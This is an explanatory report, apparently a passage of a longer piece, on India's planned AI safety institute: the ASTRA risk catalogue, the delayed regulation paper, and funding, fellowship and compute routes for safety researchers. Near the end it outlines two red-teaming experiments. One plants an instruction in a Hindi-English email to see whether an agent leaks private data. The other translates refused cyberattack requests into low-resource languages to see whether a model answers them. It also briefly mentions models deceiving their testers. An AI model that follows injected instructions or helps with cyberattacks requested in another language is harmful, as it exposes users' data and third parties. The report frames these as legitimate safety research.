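The best-known kind of candidate is a catalogue of Indian risks. In February 2026, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues published *ASTRA*, which covers education and lending. Most of them work at Ashoka University, and the EkStep Foundation funded the work. They define an AI safety risk as a hazard caused by a flaw in a system's design, and they test for one by asking whether a new version of the AI could reduce the harm. Caste bias in a lending model counts, but a flood that destroys the data centre does not, nor does an autonomous weapon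 that works as its makers intended.

ASTRA is a risk database that lists what could go wrong and where, but it does not test or score systems, so it does not refute Vatsa. Aggarwal and colleagues call their work a first step and say India has too few documented cases of AI harm. They also argue that nobody can yet estimate how likely most of these harms are, although people can judge how severe they would be.

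Turning the database into a benchmark would require, for example, expanding an entry on caste bias in lending into several hundred loan applications and agreeing on a rule for what counts as unequal treatment. Some of the method already exists. DECASTE, a 2025 study cited by Aggarwal and colleagues, found caste stereotypes in the output of large language models.

Demand for such tests should grow, because participating companies at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi promised to evaluate their models in more languages and to work with local groups on under-represented ones. The companies kept the right to choose the languages, benchmarks and models, so they will adopt an Indian test only if they consider it good enough.

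ASTRA shows that a university team can do careful groundwork on Indian harms without instructions from a hub, which slightly strengthens the case for a network. But if Vatsa is right, scattered groups have not turned such groundwork into a shared test, which is a job for a hub with technical staff. The need for a shared test is a moderate argument for a stronger centre, but not for a central laboratory, because writing a lending benchmark does not require a secure building.

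### The delayed consultation paper

A new law could change what the institute is for. Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper on 8 October 2026, saying it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI. The paper would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal solution", meaning rules backed by technical tools, and said industry must take primary responsibility. On 23 October he went further, saying AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

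The techno-legal approach would suit several existing projects. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or a competent authority flags it. An authority needs a reliable way to tell whether a video is fake before flagging it. Three of the 13 projects are building detectors that would meet this need if they work.

The ministry has attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported on 6 December. This gives the central-laboratory side some support, because it means frontier models are already affecting Indian rule-making even though India does not build them. But until the ministry publishes the paper, nobody outside government can tell whether it will propose testing before release, or whether the institute would do that testing.

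## Openings for researchers in India

The hub-and-spoke model would create safety jobs at universities and companies around India, but those jobs depend on an institute that the government has not yet formally constituted. In December 2026, researchers could get more usable help from other parts of the IndiaAI Mission and from universities, though nearly all of it came through an organisation.

| Route | Status in December 2026 | How a person gets in |
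|---|---|---|
| Post in an institute cell | Planned; the call for partners has closed | A job at a partner institution |
| Funded safety project | Second call closed; more projects planned | A faculty member or an organisation applies |
| IndiaAI fellowship | Running; intake dates need checking | Enrolment at an eligible institution |
| Subsidised computing | Open | Registration on the Mission's portal |
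| University centre | Open when a centre has vacancies | A job, a degree or a collaboration |

### A post in an institute cell

The call for partners closed on 9 July 2025, a month after its original deadline of 9 June. IndiaAI accepted applications from public and private universities, research institutions, autonomous bodies, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, and submitting a second meant disqualification, according to fundsforNGOs. IndiaAI encouraged joint applications that set out clearly who would do what.

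Academic applicants needed an existing laboratory with servers, project staff and relevant publications. For companies, Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to hold at least 51% of the shares, and subsidiaries of foreign corporations could not apply. The ban on subsidiaries probably excludes the Indian research arms of foreign technology companies. For example, Kalika Bali, who spoke about caste at the 2026 summit, has the kind of knowledge the network is meant to gather, but she works for Microsoft, which probably could not host a cell.

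Individuals could not apply. A professor who wanted to run a cell had to persuade the university to use its only proposal on the idea and pay half the cost. An independent researcher first had to find an eligible host.

If the hub picks ten partners, the staffing rule that Kumar reports would create at least 30 technical posts and ten jobs for cell leaders. The partners would presumably do the hiring, so they may advertise the jobs on university and company websites. But there is no start date. In July 2026 the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that the institute was being established, according to the news agency ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

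Anyone offered one of these posts may want to ask how long the money will last. The Mission's five-year budget dates from March 2024, so a cell that opened in mid-2027 would have less than two years of funding left unless the government renewed the programme.

### A funded project

The second call for safety projects closed on 9 February 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2024). The Mission intends to add projects once it has set up the institute.

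IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* is the best guide to what a future call might require. It has no date or deadline. Stress testing was a theme of the second call, so these rules may belong to that round or a later one, and applicants should check with IndiaAI before writing a 15-page proposal.

A stress test, in this call, checks how an AI system behaves under bad conditions such as a cyberattack, corrupted data or a surge of users. Each proposal must cover at least two of four areas:

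- how the model handles unfamiliar, noisy, multilingual or deliberately manipulative inputs;
- whether the whole system keeps working when connections or other software fail;
- harmful outputs and unequal performance, for example in smaller language communities;
- leaks of private data, theft of the model and other misuse.

IndiaAI pays at most Rs 1 crore for one year. It does not provide computing power or pay for computers. Overheads and contingencies can each take up to 5% of the budget and travel up to 10%, which leaves at least Rs 80 lakh of a Rs 1 crore budget for staff and other direct costs. At a university, a regular faculty member must lead the project, so a postdoctoral researcher could do most of the work but could not apply as its leader.

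Under these terms, a project's grant holder must report at least every six months and owns the intellectual property. Reporting and ownership rules for the institute's cells remain unsettled. The government can use project results free of charge for non-commercial purposes. IndiaAI can also take over ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty", which is a serious risk for a startup that hopes to sell its testing tool. Work with a foreign partner needs IndiaAI's prior approval.

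IndiaAI also excludes one-off benchmarks that nobody can reuse. The rule is awkward if Vatsa is right that India lacks safety benchmarks. A team could probably satisfy it by building software that generates new test questions, with the benchmark as its first output.

The four areas leave more room for work on frontier models than the list of past winners suggests. For example, a team could hide an instruction in an email, written in a mixture of Hindi and English, and record whether an AI agent that reads the email follows the instruction and sends out private data. This experiment would fall under the first area because it tests for prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model reads, and under the fourth because it tests for data leaks.

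### An IndiaAI fellowship

The fellowships are for AI students in general, so a student who wants to work on safety must choose that topic and find a supervisor for it. In December 2024 MeitY described annual awards for 400 B.Tech and 500 M.Tech students at recognised engineering institutions. It had also asked the 50 top-ranked research institutes to take on PhD scholars.

In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau wrote that government initiatives "are supporting" 500 PhDs, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, or 13,500 people in total. That number is probably a target. By July the Mission had awarded 686 fellowships, ANI reported, about 5% of the total. Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for exam candidates, reports that the 686 fellowships are spread over 178 institutions, an average of about four each,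 so students may want to ask their own institution whether it takes part and when it next selects fellows.

A smaller option for people who have finished their studies is to mentor students. IndiaAI has invited companies and individuals to do this under an agreement that involves no money. An experienced engineer could use it to steer a few students towards AI safety.

### Subsidised computing

Computing is the Mission's most open route. Researchers, faculty, students, IndiaAI fellows, startups, small firms and government bodies can all use the portal. IndiaAI asks them to register through a government digital identity service and supply documents for their category. Requests below 5,000 chip-hours get automatic approval each month, and a committee reviews larger ones, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).

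Take a researcher who needs 1,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 NVL, a chip for training and running large models. That is about six weeks of continuous use, well under the 5,000-hour limit. In January 2025 the lowest on-demand bid was Rs 140 an hour, and the Mission offered to pay up to 40% of it:

| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Market price, January 2025 | Rs 456.31 | Rs 456,310 |
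| Mission price before subsidy | Rs 140 | Rs 140,000 |
| Mission price after the full 40% subsidy | Rs 84 | Rs 84,000 |

The subsidy saves Rs 56,000, but the low bid had already saved more than five times as much.

Today's price is less clear. In 2026 the Press Information Bureau and Business Standard (2026) gave a rate of about Rs 65 an hour, which would bring the bill down to Rs 65,000. But that is a general figure for the Mission's chips, and some cost far more. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists a machine with eight A100s, an older chip, at about Rs 3,176 an hour in March 2026, or nearly Rs 400 per chip. A researcher should look up the exact configuration on the portal before writing a budget.

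The subsidy also favours people who build models over people who test them, for no obvious safety reason. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, startups building foundation models can get free computing, while running finished models is still subsidised at 40%. Most safety testing consists of running finished models, so for the same 1,000 hours, a company building a model could pay nothing while the team checking it for dangerous behaviour would pay Rs 84,000.

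A low price also doesn't guarantee access to a chip. The Takshashila Institution argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, because the government has to vet applicants for a limited supply. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that Indian AI builders were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that the Mission's suppliers might sell capacity abroad.

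Safety researchers may feel the shortage less than model builders do. By August 2026 the Mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average was about 39,000 chip-hours per project, compared with 1,000 in the example.

Some researchers can avoid the portal. The Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru charges users of its own cluster Rs 9 per chip-hour, including on its H100 machines, according to its *Upcoming Usage Charges*. A thousand chip-hours there would cost Rs 9,000, about a ninth of the subsidised price in the example. It makes sense for anyone with a university post to ask about local machines first.

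### University centres and other employers

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras is a natural place to start for researchers who want to work near the institute before it has its own staff. CeRAI hosted a conclave on safe and trusted AI with the IndiaAI Mission in Chennai on 11 December 2025 (Press Information Bureau, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*, 2025). The event contributed to the AI summit in New Delhi two months later.

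Its main proposal was an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of datasets, benchmarks, tools and governance methods for developing countries. CeRAI's event page, *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, lists planned speakers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Researchers could register for the public talks. About 20 people attended each of two closed roundtables in person to discuss the Commons and India's governance guidelines.

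The conclave is good evidence of CeRAI's connections but little evidence of how many people it can hire. CeRAI's website has a careers section and pages for its projects and education programmes. It also has an entry for the AI Safety Institute, which suggests that CeRAI has a role in the network but doesn't establish it.

The Tata Institute of Social Sciences and IIT Bombay also announced a centre on AI and society in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *TISS, IIT-Bombay team up for AI and society centre* (2026). The centre could suit sociologists or lawyers who would struggle to get a post in an engineering department.

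Researchers could ask for work at the 19 organisations behind the Mission's 13 safety projects. They include Digital Futures Lab, Karya and Civic Data Labs, so a researcher does not have to be at an IIT. Joining a team that already has a grant also avoids the wait for another call for proposals.

### Local harms and frontier risks

A researcher's subject may matter as much as the route. Seven of the 13 projects deal with bias or deepfakes. The portfolio has little to join for someone who wants to study whether a frontier model deceives its testers or can break into computer systems on its own.

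This is a problem for the government's ambitions. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. The Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said afterwards that India must be part of consultations on safety rules, Business Standard reported. India will have more to contribute if some of its researchers have studied AI incidents themselves.

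The case for the current emphasis is that Indian researchers should work where they have an advantage. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper without government help, while India's real strength is its languages, 22 with official status and hundreds more. The chip shortage that Business Standard reported two months later counts against his claim about computing, at least in the short run. He is writing about data for building models, but his point about languages applies even better to testing. A researcher in Patna who speaks Maithili can write test questions that a much richer laboratory in London would struggle to produce, without needing a large computing cluster.

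The two kinds of work also overlap. For example, a researcher could take requests for help with a cyberattack that a frontier model refuses in English, translate them into Maithili or Santali, and count how many the model answers. This needs access only to a released model, and the result would interest the developer as much as the Indian government.

It is most practical for a student to find a supervisor before applying for a fellowship and computing time. A faculty member can prepare a joint proposal now, with a partner who covers a second language or sector, so that it is ready when IndiaAI opens another call. An engineer in a company could build testing tools with a university group, which would also give both the record of collaboration that IndiaAI looks for in proposals. Independent researchers are in the weakest position and should look for a host before applying for a grant.

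Researchers should not plan around the institute's timetable or the delayed consultation paper on AI regulation. A law requiring safety tests could create far more jobs than the cells would, but neither set of jobs is open to applicants yet.
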